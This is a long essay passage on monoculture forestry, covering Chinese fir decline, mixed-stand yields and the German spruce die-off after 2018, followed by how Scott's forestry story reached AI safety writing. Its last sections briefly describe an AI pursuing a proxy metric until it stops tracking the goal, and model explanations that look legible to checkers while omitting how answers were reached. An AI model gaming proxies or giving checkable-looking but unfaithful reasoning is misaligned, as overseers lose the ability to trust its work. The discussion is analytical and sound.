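Chinese landowners were replanting fir for timber by the twelfth century. The plantations have expanded greatly since the 1950s and now cover over 12 million hectares, according to *Response of Bacterial and Fungal Soil Communities to Chinese Fir*, and growers have shortened the rotation to about 20 years. Evans cites Chinese studies in which productivity fell by about 10 percent from the first crop to the second and by up to another 40 percent from the second to the third, which at worst would leave the third crop producing little more than half as much as the first. *Drought stress introduces growth, physiological traits and ecological stoichiometry changes* cites a milder decline of 7 to 23 percent in the height of the tallest trees.

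Many growers remove the whole tree, burn what is left and cultivate the soil so intensively that bamboo and grass invade. Evans thinks these practices contribute a lot to the decline, and the Chinese researchers Ding and Chen blamed burning and erosion rather than the fir itself. Other researchers suspect that fir roots release substances that harm the next crop, or that repeated planting changes the soil microbes. If either is right, monoculture is at least partly responsible. These explanations are hard to rule out until growers reverse the decline by changing only their methods, as the South Australians did. *The Growth and Physiological Metabolic Responses of Cunninghamia lanceolata Saplings*, a recent paper, still describes the decline as increasingly prominent.

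There is less evidence on teak. Java has about 600,000 hectares of teak, and in 1992 the state forestry company blamed poor sites on repeated planting. In India, foresters worried about a "pure teak problem" in the 1930s, but research didn't generally confirm that second crops were worse. Later Indian studies did find that teak plantations yielded less than foresters had predicted, which they attributed to poor supervision, late planting, poor aftercare and too much farming between the young trees. Bare soil under teak also erodes easily. In Trinidad, erosion under teak was 2.5 to 9 times as high as under natural forest.

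Disease, not poor soil, led Sumatra's pulp industry to replace *Acacia mangium* completely with eucalyptus between 2012 and 2017, according to *Sustaining plantation forest productivity in Sumatra over three decades*. The industry could replace its main species within six years because it felled its trees young. On a 100-year rotation, foresters would have had to fell most of the forest early or keep diseased trees for decades. This kind of failure can be hard to see in long records, because the land may keep producing wood after its original species has failed.

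### Do mixtures grow more wood?

The founders of scientific forestry disagreed about mixed stands before anyone had good measurements. In 1804 Hartig wanted to convert every mixture of conifers and broadleaves into pure stands as soon as circumstances allowed. Cotta called wanting pure stands everywhere a harmful prejudice, because different species use different resources. Research stations began long-term trials in the 1870s, and their early results mostly supported Hartig's view. Pretzsch (2005), in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests*, reports that on many sites pure Norway spruce or Douglas fir produced far more than any mixture.

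Pretzsch compares stands by dry weight rather than volume because a cubic metre of beech weighs nearly one and a half times as much as one of spruce. In nine experimental areas, researchers grew pure spruce next to mixtures of spruce and beech. By age 100, the mixture had produced only 70 percent as much as pure spruce on cool, acid sites that suit spruce. On warm, lime-rich sites that suit beech, it had produced up to 130 percent as much as pure spruce, but no more than pure beech. In all the spruce–beech studies available to Pretzsch, the mixture's output was between those of the two pure stands.

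Claims that mixtures yield more often depend on the comparison. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yields of two pure stands, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are each species' share of the mixture, then the yield to expect without any interaction is

expected yield = *m*₁*p*₁ + *m*₂*p*₂

In Pretzsch's example, pure spruce produces 800 tonnes per hectare and pure beech 480, so an equal mixture should produce 640. If it actually produces 700, it is 9 percent above the expected yield but 12.5 percent below pure spruce. An ecologist could correctly report that mixing raised growth, but an owner who wanted only wood would still plant pure spruce.

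Ecologists have found that two species produce up to 30 and 50 percent more than one in grasslands and natural forests. Pretzsch thinks these results apply to managed forests only to a very limited extent. Some mixtures do produce more than either species grown alone, usually when one needs a lot of light and the other tolerates shade. In Austria, larch with spruce produced 22 to 28 percent more than pure spruce and 2 to 13 percent more than pure larch. In Finland, pine with birch produced 10 percent more than pure pine and 14 percent more than pure birch. Researchers in Hawaii reported a gain of 50 percent when they grew eucalyptus with a tree that fixes nitrogen from the air.

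These trials probably underestimate the advantages of mixtures, because researchers usually abandon plots after a disaster and keep measuring the undisturbed ones. If storms and insects destroyed, to use invented percentages, 20 percent of what the pure spruce in the example produces but only 5 percent of what the mixture produces, the spruce would deliver 640 tonnes and the mixture 665. Mixing can spread risk in practice too. In the drought of 1976, spruce growth fell sharply at one of Pretzsch's Bavarian sites, while beech was much less affected.

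### Why some plantations hold up

Leaving slash (branches, tops and foliage) on the ground is one of the clearest differences between the successes and the failures. In radiata pine, the stem makes up 80 to 90 percent of the dry weight above ground but contains only 40 to 50 percent of the nitrogen. In a 29-year-old stand in New Zealand, FAO puts the loss at 7.5 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year if loggers take only the stems, and 15 kg if they take whole trees. Rain and other sources replaced 4 to 5 kg a year.

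Field trials at Usutu tested this more directly. Clearing away the slash and litter before planting reduced the volume of the second crop at age nine by 21 percent and that of the third by 33 percent. Litter also protects the soil from rain. One Indonesian plantation that Evans cites lost 0.8 tonnes of soil per hectare a year with litter and undergrowth in place, and 79.8 tonnes without them.

Short rotations let foresters discover a problem sooner, but they don't prevent it. Chinese fir declined on a rotation of about 20 years, and frequent harvests also remove more nutrients per year. The South Australian foresters recovered because their inventory revealed the drop, they ran trials to find the cause, and they then changed the instructions for every new plantation, with results they could see within one career.

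Many successful plantations also benefit from growing a species far from its native range. Radiata pine grows about 10 m³ per hectare a year in one natural Californian stand, compared with 12 to 34 m³ in typical plantations abroad. FAO attributes part of the difference to the absence of the tree's native pests, and part to better sites and seed. But this protection may last only until those pests arrive, perhaps after one or two rotations. Norway spruce in Germany never had this advantage, because its insects were already there.

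### Could fertilizer and breeding hide the damage?

A critic could reply that plantations keep producing only because growers spend more with each replanting to make up for poorer soil. *Structural equation model was used to evaluate the effects of soil chemical*, a study of Chinese eucalyptus, makes this argument. It says that more fertilizer can keep replanted stands growing to some extent, but that this is unsustainable.

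Good evidence supports part of this objection. Average eucalyptus productivity in China doubled between the inventories of 1994–98 and 2014–18, according to *Geographical spatial distribution and productivity dynamic change of eucalyptus plantations in China*. Yet between 1993 and 2018, organic matter in the soil fell by 23 percent and total phosphorus by a third. *Effects of Successive Rotation Regimes on Carbon Stocks in Eucalyptus Plantations* reports that in a Chinese experiment, the trees produced about as much in the second crop as in the first, while carbon in the soil and undergrowth fell. Someone looking only at wood yields would have missed these changes.

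The Brazilian increase could conceal a similar loss. If better clones and fertilizer would have doubled growth on undamaged soil, an actual rise of 64 percent would mean poorer soil had reduced growth by 18 percent. Growers could test for this by replanting small plots with the original clones and amount of fertilizer at every harvest.

Usutu comes closest to such a test, because the research plots received no fertilizer and had little help from breeding. Its results on granite soils are therefore better evidence against hidden damage than Brazil's much higher yields. A plantation can also need fertilizer without its land being ruined. Farmers accept that need every year, and forest crops typically remove only a tenth to a fifth of the nutrients that arable crops do. But fertilizer costs money, and growth may drop if an owner stops buying it.

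Failed stands can also disappear from the records. In the Chinese inventories, growers had abandoned 21 to 34 percent of the eucalyptus plots between one survey and the next. Abandoning the poorest plots would have raised the average even if no stand had improved. The older studies have the opposite bias, towards problem stands. Evans takes the lack of records from most plantations as a sign that managers saw no obvious decline. That is weak evidence, because managers who don't measure their crops could easily miss a 10 percent drop.

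The results from Usutu and South Australia refute the claim that a monoculture must exhaust its soil within two or three crops. They can't rule out a slow loss over ten crops or show whether the plantations were good for anything besides wood. The World Rainforest Movement (2013), which campaigns against industrial plantations, objects that Evans studied only wood production at Usutu, not sustainability. Evans does limit his claim to what he calls "narrow-sense" sustainability, which leaves out social, economic and wider environmental effects.

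High yields also didn't protect Swaziland's plantations from sudden losses. In 2007 fires destroyed about 80 percent of another company's plantations at Piggs Peak, according to OCHA's *Swaziland* (2007), a United Nations situation report. In August 2008 fires destroyed 40 percent of Usutu's timber crop. An 11 percent gain in yield disappears if fire takes 10 percent of the larger crop. Without a comparison with mixed stands, these losses can't be blamed on monoculture in particular. In October 2009 Sappi announced plans to close the Usutu pulp mill, citing poor markets and the fires, according to Global Paper Money's *Sappi to Close Usutu Pulp Mill in South Africa* (2009).

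## Why did so much German spruce die after 2018?

German spruce was still growing well when the losses began, but nearly a fifth of the country's spruce forest lost its canopy over the next seven years.

### Storms, drought and beetles

Wind did the first large-scale damage. Storm Kolle hit the woods around Passau, in eastern Bavaria, in late summer 2017, and storm Friederike brought down trees across much of Germany in January 2018. A drought followed and lasted until 2020. It was the worst in central Europe for 250 years, measured by the soil's lack of moisture.

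Thonfeld, Kacic and colleagues, in *Forest canopy cover loss dynamics in Germany between 2017 and 2024*, tracked the damage in satellite images. Every month they compared each ten-metre square of forest with its appearance in 2017, and they counted its canopy as lost if it stayed badly disturbed for at least six months. Losses rose from about 106,000 hectares in 2018 to 177,000 in 2020, then fell to 87,000 in 2023. By September 2024 the total had reached 924,000 hectares, or 8.4 percent of Germany's forest.

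This total includes ordinary felling, because the method doesn't distinguish planned harvests from beetle attacks. Clear-felling on rotations of 80 to 120 years would by itself open up 6 to 9 percent of a forest in seven years. But many German foresters remove single trees instead, which the satellites usually miss, so routine felling probably contributed much less than that. The damage is clearer in local figures. Soest, a district in North Rhine-Westphalia, lost almost 63 percent of its conifer forest, and 42 municipalities lost more than half of all their forest.

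The spruce bark beetle killed most of the trees that died. It breeds under the bark, where its larvae eat the tissue that carries sugar from the needles to the roots. A vigorous spruce can usually stop the beetles by flooding their holes with resin, so in most years they depend on trees that are dying or have blown down. The storms left them plenty of fallen trees, and the drought weakened the ones still standing. In dry weather spruce closes the pores in its needles early, which saves water but also stops the tree from making the sugar it needs to produce resin. Pretzsch and colleagues cite research in which spruce lost more growth in droughts than fir, Douglas fir, beech or pine, while oak lost the least.

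Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 2,000 beetles to kill a healthy spruce but only 200 to kill a dry one. Then 100,000 beetles can kill either 50 healthy trees or 500 dry ones, and each dead tree releases a new brood. Heat also shortens the time between broods. If each generation is five times as large as the last, two generations in a summer multiply the beetles by 25, and three multiply them by 125. *Tree species–specific forest canopy cover loss in Germany (2018–2024)* (Wegler, Thonfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites Austrian research in which high temperatures allowed two generations a year at elevations up to 1,400 metres.

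In a pure stand of mature spruce, each new brood of bark beetles finds another suitable tree within a few metres. The journalist Gabriel Popkin described the result in a Science article, excerpted in the Organikos blog post *The New Forestry In Germany*. Friederike and Jörg von Beyme owned nearly 500 hectares of forest near Schwenda, in eastern Germany. Their tall spruces had seemed healthy but died within three weeks.

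### What the losses cost

The von Beymes hurried to cut and sell the dead and infested trees. Thousands of other owners did the same, and the timber market collapsed. The couple ended up with logs worth less than it had cost to cut and stack them, and they don't expect to profit from spruce for 20 years.

Raising the interest rate slightly to account for disasters hides the loss from lower wood prices when many stands die together. Owners can sell salvaged wood at close to the normal price if stands die here and there over 80 years, but the price falls if the same number die within three years and everyone has to sell at once.

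*Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory* (Riedel, 2024), based on measurements of more than 520,000 trees, reports that the area of spruce shrank by 460,000 hectares between 2012 and 2022, and that pine overtook it as the most common tree. The volume of standing spruce fell by 220 million m³, or 18.2 percent, after 2017. That is about three years of Germany's entire timber harvest. *The future of the German spruce* (2025), in the trade publication Timber-Online, predicts that spruce will be plentiful until 2035, but that stock and supply will be only half their current levels from 2050.

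Wood growth across all species was about 20 percent lower than in the previous inventory. Riedel attributes the drop to the loss of spruce, the long drought, and the aging of the forest. This is the closest the national figures come to the fall in production that Scott describes, but it wasn't second-crop decline.

Germany's forest has released more carbon than it has absorbed since 2017. Living trees lost 41.5 million tonnes of carbon in five years. Dead wood gained 11.3 million tonnes, and the soil did not make up the difference. Öko-Institut, an environmental research organisation, found that broadleaved trees were still adding carbon in those years, but only about half as fast as before.

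### Was it the species, the site or the monoculture?

Wegler and colleagues matched the satellite record to a map showing which tree species were dominant in 2016. The table gives the percentage of each kind of forest that lost its canopy between 2018 and 2024, in six states and in Germany as a whole.

| State | Spruce | Pine | Beech | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony-Anhalt | 76.7 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
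| North Rhine-Westphalia | 58.7 | 16.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Hesse | 42.1 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Brandenburg | 28.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Schleswig-Holstein | 9.2 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bavaria | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 18.6 | 7.4 | about 1 | about 1 |

The choice of species mattered greatly. In North Rhine-Westphalia, spruce forest lost its canopy at about 35 times the rate of beech forest. Satellite data exaggerate this contrast because they miss scattered dead trees, and beeches often die one at a time. But in a count of individual trees in central Germany, which Wegler and colleagues cite, about 50 percent of the spruces and 7 percent of the beeches died under similar conditions in the drought of 2018 and 2019.

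Location mattered almost as much. Spruce covers about 42 percent of Bavaria's forest, but only 7 percent of that spruce lost its canopy, roughly what normal rotational clear-felling would remove. A large area of spruce was therefore not enough by itself to cause a collapse. Thonfeld and colleagues warn that Bavaria could still suffer one, and losses have already increased in the north of the state.

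Planting spruce outside its natural range made it more vulnerable, but whether a site was dry and warm at the time seems to have mattered more. Spruce doesn't grow naturally in lowland Schleswig-Holstein, but the state lost only 9.2 percent, probably because its climate is cool and damp. In Austria, a first wave of beetle damage hit forests below 600 metres between 2015 and 2018. A second reached mountain forests in the south in 2021 and 2022, after storms and snow had broken trees there. The two waves were about equally severe at their peaks.

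The effect of monoculture is much harder to isolate. Thonfeld and colleagues found that a district's share of spruce predicted its total loss better than any other feature they tested, including temperature and rainfall. But districts with more spruce would lose more forest even if the beetles never spread from one stand to another, because spruce was the species that died. The finding therefore doesn't show that a spruce is in greater danger when it has more spruces around it.

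A uniform forest doesn't necessarily collapse in a severe drought. Pine covers about 70 percent of the forest in Brandenburg, and pine forests across Germany are less mixed than spruce forests, yet only 6.3 percent of Brandenburg's pine lost its canopy. Spruce evidently didn't need to dominate the landscape to die at a high rate. It covers barely 1 percent of Brandenburg's forest but lost 28 percent of its canopy according to one species map and 49 percent according to another.

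Mixing species within a stand probably still helps. Storm damage in Italy led to beetle outbreaks mainly in dense, even-aged stands of mature spruce, and several German studies found that recent disasters mostly affected uniform conifer stands. But foresters planted such stands on many of the driest and warmest sites. A fair test would compare pure and mixed spruce on the same slope. The satellite map doesn't allow this comparison because it assigns each square to a single species.

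The official statistics don't help much either, because they count a stand as mixed when other species make up as little as 10 percent of its basal area. By that definition 75 percent of spruce forest is mixed, but a stand that is nine-tenths spruce would be little different from a pure one for a beetle.

### An optimized forest in a new climate

The die-off looks like an example of distribution shift, in which the conditions a system operates under come to differ from those it was fitted to. Foresters chose spruce and measured it for their yield tables in a cooler climate. It outgrew most of the alternatives in that climate, then died off in a drought worse than any German foresters had experienced.

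Drought and warming turned a choice of site that was already questionable into a disaster. Wiedemann had found spruce growing badly at middle and lower altitudes in Saxony in the 1920s, long before the recent warming. Spruce on such sites could tolerate little further drying. In the cooler parts of Bavaria it could tolerate more, and most of it survived the same years. According to Wegler and colleagues, however, projections for the end of the century show no suitable climate for spruce in Germany except in isolated high parts of the Alps.

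Gayer had described beetle outbreaks following storms in the 1860s and 1870s. But foresters hadn't before faced three dry years in a row immediately after a major storm, with summers warm enough for the beetles to keep multiplying.

The ecologist C. S. Holling and the conservation biologist Gary Meffe offered a more general explanation for such failures in their 1996 paper *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*. They argued that managers often begin by suppressing troublesome variation, such as floods, fires or insect outbreaks. This works at first, so people make investments that depend on the new stability, and the managers concentrate on doing the same thing more cheaply. Meanwhile the system loses its ability to absorb shocks, and the next shock does more damage than it would have before. They recommended keeping as much of the natural variation as possible.

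Parts of the German case fit the lesson well. Sawmills had specialized in conifer logs 20 to 40 centimetres thick, so the industry depended on the uniform crop. Variety also protected the country's total stock of timber, which was roughly the same in 2022 as in 2012 despite the loss of spruce, because the volumes of beech, oak and pine all increased.

But Holling and Meffe mainly argue that suppressing variation makes a system fragile, as happened when foresters put out the small fires in Oregon's Blue Mountains. German foresters couldn't suppress droughts, and there is little evidence that controlling small beetle outbreaks made the one after 2018 worse. The main weakness came from planting spruce, which needs a lot of water, on dry ground. The case supports spreading risk across several species, but it is only weak evidence that preventing small disturbances makes a forest fragile.

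### The forest in 2025 and 2026

The worst of the spruce die-off seems to be over, at least for now. Damaged timber fell from 34.8 million m³ in 2023 to 23.1 million in 2024 and 9.7 million in 2025, according to agriculture ministry figures in osna.fm's *Shifting German Forests*. The 2023 figure was nearly half of an average year's harvest, so the damage was still severe three years after the drought ended. The ministry says damage has fallen partly because summer rain in 2025 held back the beetles and partly because many older conifers had already died.

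Crown surveys have a similar problem. The Thünen-Institut (2025), the federal research institute that coordinates the forest inventory, reported that the share of moderately damaged spruces had fallen from 28.6 to 27.2 percent. It warned that the share may have fallen only because new trees had replaced dead ones in the sample. In Saxony-Anhalt, the regional institute's *WZE-Ergebnisse für alle Baumarten* (2025) no longer gives a reliable result for spruce because too few are left.

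In May 2026 the ministry published the 2025 national survey and announced that the forest's condition had stabilized. Uhlmann (2026) called this whitewashing in a newspaper report, *Man sieht den Wald ohne Bäume nicht*. Only 21 percent of trees had full crowns, compared with about 40 percent when the surveys began in the 1980s. Both descriptions are defensible. Fewer trees died in 2025 than in 2024, and a forest can be stable while in poor condition.

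The stability may not have lasted. In November 2026 Baden-Württemberg reported record crown thinning, badly damaged beeches and more bark beetle attacks (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, *Umwelt in BW*, 2026). Berger's *NRW-Zustandsbericht 2026* (2026) reported clearly worse survey results in North Rhine-Westphalia too, with beech and oak suffering from heat and drought. Beech survived 2018 to 2020 much better than spruce, but these results make it a less obvious replacement. Even in 2025, 10 percent of Hesse's beeches had lost more than 60 percent of their leaves, against a long-term average of 4.1 percent (NW-FVA, 2025).

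Federal policy is to convert the forest to productive mixed stands that can cope with a changing climate. The ministry offers up to €100 million through a programme for agricultural structure and coastal protection that runs through 2026, and pays separately for climate protection and biodiversity. About 14,000 hectares needed replanting because of the damage in 2025 alone. €100 million would be about €217 for each of the 460,000 hectares that spruce lost between the two inventories. Critics such as Fabian Fahl, a Left Party politician, say the government is spending far too little.

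### Clear the dead trees or leave them?

Foresters fell infested spruces to destroy the beetle brood before it flies to other trees. This works if they find the trees in time, which is difficult because a newly infested spruce can still have a green crown. Once the beetles have left, removing the dead trunk no longer protects neighbouring trees, although the owner may still want to sell it or keep it from falling on a path.

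In August 2026, ntv's *Erfolgreicher Kampf gegen Borkenkäfer im Bayerischen Wald* reported that control measures in the Bavarian Forest were working after years of heavy damage. But rain had also held back beetles elsewhere in 2025. To show how much felling infested trees contributed, researchers would need comparable stands where foresters had left such trees alone.

Pierre Ibisch, an ecologist in Eberswalde, the town where Möller ran the Prussian forest academy, is one of the best-known critics of clearing and replanting. He and his colleague Jeanette Blumröder have been taking measurements in a pine forest that burned in 2018 and is now regrowing without planting. One argument for leaving damaged forest alone is that even dead trunks give some shade, while a cleared slope becomes hotter and drier, which makes it harder for seedlings to survive. Thonfeld and colleagues cite work by Blumröder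 and Ibisch as part of the evidence that changes in forest structure can affect cooling and rainfall nearby.

Supporters of planting reply that the forest also has to supply wood, and that natural regrowth depends on nearby seeds, many of which may be spruce if the site is near a dead spruce plantation. Trees that suit today's climate may also do badly in 2100. Riedel argues that foresters will have to introduce species suited to the new conditions, even if this means felling some older trees to make room.

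According to Riedel, 91 percent of Germany's young forest already comes from natural regeneration and 7.1 percent from planting, mainly in Douglas fir stands. Douglas fir grows 15.4 m³ per hectare a year, and its total volume rose by 32 percent in ten years. It may well be a good addition to German forests. But planting large pure stands of one fast-growing conifer, as Plochmann wanted to do with Douglas fir in 1969, would repeat the risk taken with spruce, using a species that German foresters have known for much less time.

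The dispute extends to the official data. When the inventory came out, Ibisch pointed out that its figures dated from 2022 and that the forest had continued to decline (Clean Energy Wire). The large volume of damaged timber in 2023 supports him. *Waldökosystembericht 2026* (Ibisch, Welle and colleagues, November 2026) presented a rival assessment and called the data and sample behind the official reports inadequate. Its satellite maps can show damage between the inventory's sample points, but the inventory teams measure trunks and young trees that satellites can't see. It would be unwise to rely on only one of these sources when deciding what to plant.

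### What could a forester have known in 1920?

A forester planting spruce in 1920 could have known from Gayer's book, published in 1886, that pure stands were vulnerable to wind and beetles, but couldn't reasonably have predicted the climate of 2018. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the planet, but he expected the warming to take centuries.

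Even a forester who took the beetles seriously might have planted spruce. In the example from Pretzsch's mixture research, a hectare of pure spruce produces 800 tonnes of wood, while an equal mixture with beech produces 400 tonnes of spruce and 240 of beech. Let *q* be the chance that the spruce dies before harvest and becomes worthless, whether or not it grows among beech. The two choices give the same expected yield when

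800 × (1 − *q*) = 400 × (1 − *q*) + 240

so *q* is 0.4. Someone who wanted only wood would need to expect a 40 percent chance of losing the spruce before the mixture became the better choice. If mixing also protected the spruce, a lower chance would be enough. If the owner could still sell the dead trees, it would have to be higher. Spruce losses passed 40 percent in North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse, but were far below it in Bavaria. In 1920 nobody could have put a reliable number on that risk for the next hundred years.

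Spruce planted in 1920 on an 80-year rotation would also have been ready to fell in 2000, well before the drought. Most of the spruce growing when the drought came were younger. The average German spruce in 2012 was 68 years old, which dates it to the mid-1940s. After the Second World War, the Allies demanded timber as reparations, and foresters planted large areas with spruce and pine where beech and oak would have grown naturally. They needed wood quickly and had good reasons to choose conifers, but Wiedemann's study of failing spruce in Saxony was already available to them.

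## How did the forestry story reach writing about AI safety?

Scott published *Seeing Like a State* in 1998, twenty years before the drought that killed so much German spruce, so the die-off did not help make his forestry story famous. Bloggers and academics separately brought the story into writing about AI. The bloggers summarized the book for programmers and for readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. They soon stopped mentioning forestry but kept using the word "legibility". Academics mostly worked from the book itself, and a few of them kept the forestry example.

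### Rao's recipe for failure

In 2010, Venkatesh Rao, who runs the blog Ribbonfarm, summarized Scott's argument in *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility*. Forestry is his first example and takes up one paragraph. Officials cared only about revenue, measured only what affected it, and gradually turned varied forests into orderly stands of the highest-yielding trees. Rao calls the resulting catastrophes "inevitable".

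Scott doesn't go that far, because he blames full-scale disaster on authoritarian planning as well as simplification. Rao also skips the excellent first crop and goes straight from the planting to the catastrophe.

His main addition is a seven-step "recipe" in which someone looks at a complicated reality, fails to understand it, and decides that the reality is irrational. They then imagine a tidier version, take its tidiness as a sign that it is rational, use their power to impose it, and watch it fail. The recipe fits Brasília better than German forestry. The foresters mainly wanted to know how much wood they could sell each year, although some reformers did dismiss useful pasture as neglected woodland.

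Rao also suggested that the pattern arises because apparent chaos makes people anxious and legibility calms them. He called this a conjecture and based it on an anecdote about brain scans. He also treated the pattern as a basic failure of human thought that affects companies and individuals as well as states. This mattered more for later writing on technology, because a software company could ignore a danger that came only from authoritarian states. Rao acknowledged that standardization sometimes turns out well, as with time zones.

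### What Alexander's summary left out

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed the book on his blog Slate Star Codex on 16 March 2017. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, tells the forestry story as a joke about Enlightenment rationalists who thought they knew better than peasants. It differs from Scott's version in several ways:

| | Scott (1998) | Alexander (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Old forest | Often "severely degraded" already, though sometimes old growth | Whatever trees happened to grow |
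| New forest | Often one species in rows, but never as regular as planned | Identical Norway spruces in a rectangular grid |
| First crop | Fast-growing and very profitable | Not mentioned |
| Decline | After replanting with conifers, 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations | Stunted trees "after a generation" |
| Villagers | Lost pasture, firewood and other goods | Suffered an economic collapse |

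Alexander's most important omission is the first crop. He jokes that "for some reason" everyone involved got promoted and the method spread across the world. Scott gives the reason, which is that the first crop was very profitable and its success outlasted the careers of the foresters who planted it. Leaving it out turns a story about misleading success into one about officials who carried on with an obvious failure.

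Alexander also suggests that an intact forest might have been more productive than the spruce, and that the state preferred the spruce because it was easier to tax. The German trials that Pretzsch reviewed don't support the first suggestion as a general claim, since pure spruce produced more wood than mixtures on many sites. The villagers' hardship is well documented, but the court cases and theft records don't show a general economic collapse.

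The end of the review is much more careful. Alexander lists Scott's concessions, adds that "modern timber farms seem pretty successful", and wonders what is left of the argument. He thinks gradual change may explain why scientific farming worked in the West and failed when governments suddenly imposed it on Tanzania. He points out that local people can be wrong, as when they refuse vaccines. A reader can't tell from Scott's examples when to trust the villagers over the experts.

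Alexander then asks what the book means for the rationalist movement around LessWrong. He is wary of rationalists giving advice in practical fields with centuries of accumulated know-how. He is more optimistic about their work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, because there is no long tradition of dealing with it for them to override. So the best-known retelling among people who worry about AI suggests that one of Scott's main lessons applies less to their own subject.

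Someone later posted the review's first and last sections on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. These sections included both the joke and the doubts. The only comment is an automatic summary, so the post is poor evidence that effective altruists took much interest in forestry. The LessWrong post *Legibility* quotes Rao's recipe alongside Alexander's explanation of why planners behave this way.

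### From legibility to Goodhart's law

Ribbonfarm also published the essay that connects Rao's idea most directly to AI safety. In *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016), David Manheim links "imposed legibility" to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. He tries to explain the failure in more detail than a recipe does.

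In one of Manheim's examples, students who get good grades in a first university statistics course usually do well in the second, so the first grade is a useful predictor. But if the university raises grades in the first course by marking more generously, students learn nothing extra and will do no better in the second. He thinks such failures are especially likely when people reduce a complicated situation to a single number, when they ignore what causes the number to change, and when they start treating the number as the goal.

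Two years later, Manheim returned to the subject with Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several ways optimizing harder for a metric can become useless or harmful. The paper is much closer to the technical literature than Rao's essay is.

According to LessWrong's reference page on *Goodhart's Law*, if people make a powerful AI pursue a stand-in for what they care about, the stand-in will stop being a good guide. The page gives the example of a Soviet factory that managers graded on the number of shoes it produced, so it made large numbers of tiny, useless ones. This example is easier to use than the forestry story because it takes one sentence to tell and the workers plainly cheat the measure. In the forestry story, the first spruce crop took about eighty years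 to grow, and nobody had to cheat.

### Where AI writers mention the forest

The forestry case itself seems uncommon in technical work on AI safety. Three searches of arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, found one paper that applies it directly to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Two web searches for similar posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, found none. Five searches are too few to establish how many uses exist.

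The one direct use is in *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), a review article in the journal *AI and Ethics* that applies seven concepts from anthropology to AI, including monoculture. Schmer-Galunder begins with "model collapse", in which AI models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. She then retells Scott's story and infers that "optimizing complex systems around reductive metrics destroys the conditions that sustain them".

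Schmer-Galunder's comparison is mainly about culture. English dominates the text that models are trained on, and she fears that one set of assumptions about people and values will crowd out others. She also objects to the common practice of inferring people's values from their behaviour and then optimizing for those values. She argues that the damage, as in the forest, may become visible only after several generations.

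She mentions that the first crop succeeded, which Rao and Alexander left out. But she says that "the dying of the forest" followed from the monoculture, which repeats the mistake about *Waldsterben*. Her claim that diverse systems are more resilient everywhere in nature is also too broad. Brandenburg's fairly uniform pine forests, for example, lost little of their canopy in the recent drought.

Her concern about culture doesn't depend on either claim. People whose languages and values are missing from an AI system can lose out even if the system works well for everyone else, just as villagers lost their pasture while the timber grew.

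Other writers on technology mention the forest only in passing. In *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier describe how "a tangled and primeval forest became a monoculture timber operation", then move on to computing. The word "primeval" does not fit the many woods that Scott called degraded. Farrell and Berjon's essay on rewilding the internet gives the forest a much larger role, but its subject is the concentration of power over the internet.

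Some papers on AI use Scott's book for other purposes. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on his account of *mētis*, or practical local knowledge, to argue that many centres of decision can succeed where a single planner fails.

The word "monoculture" doesn't always come from Scott either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who compares AI to an invasive species, writes in *On green* that talk of an AI "tiling" the universe, or filling it with copies of one thing, brings to mind the monocultures such species often create. He thinks people who worry about AI may be too quick to dismiss respect for nature and tradition, though he also finds such respect too passive and too attached to the status quo.

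Other researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decisions depend on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They accept that using several algorithms has an informational advantage, as long as the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives. A similar condition applied to forests, where a mixture could produce more than the average of two pure stands but less than the better one.

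### What "legible" means in AI research

When Scott called a population legible, he was mostly worried about what a distant authority would do with its records.

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) takes the word "legible" directly from Scott but applies it to any system that processes information. Something is legible to a system if the system can perceive, represent or process it. A music streaming service, for example, can record which song someone plays but not whether they are working or entertaining friends. The paper proposes using language models to make more of this context legible on a large scale.

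This treats the problem as one of missing detail, which is only half of Scott's complaint. A more detailed description can also harm people by making them easier to find. Scott started with nomads, who had good reasons not to want the state to know where they were. In *Book Review*, Alexander gives the example of the Netherlands, where a very accurate census helped the Nazis find Jews, and adds that officials elsewhere sometimes saved people by burning the records.

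Researchers also call a model's reasoning legible when a person or another model can follow and check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used the word this way in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to get school maths problems right could make its written solutions harder to check. They then trained it to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, and people with limited time found these solutions easier to check.

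Scott was concerned about powerful states using legibility to supervise people. Here it helps people supervise a powerful system, but part of his warning still applies. The training changes the reasoning to suit the reader, so an explanation could be clear and still leave out how the model reached its answer.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, gave "legible" another meaning in November 2025. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a safety problem is legible if company leaders and government policymakers find it obvious or can understand it. Dai expects them to hold back an AI system until its legible problems are solved, but not to wait for solutions to illegible ones.

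Dai concludes from this that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making obscure problems legible matters most. Suppose a system has five unsolved problems and the leaders understand three of them. Once researchers solve those three, the leaders release the system with two problems remaining. Solving the third problem therefore brings the release forward, whereas explaining the fourth to the leaders delays it.

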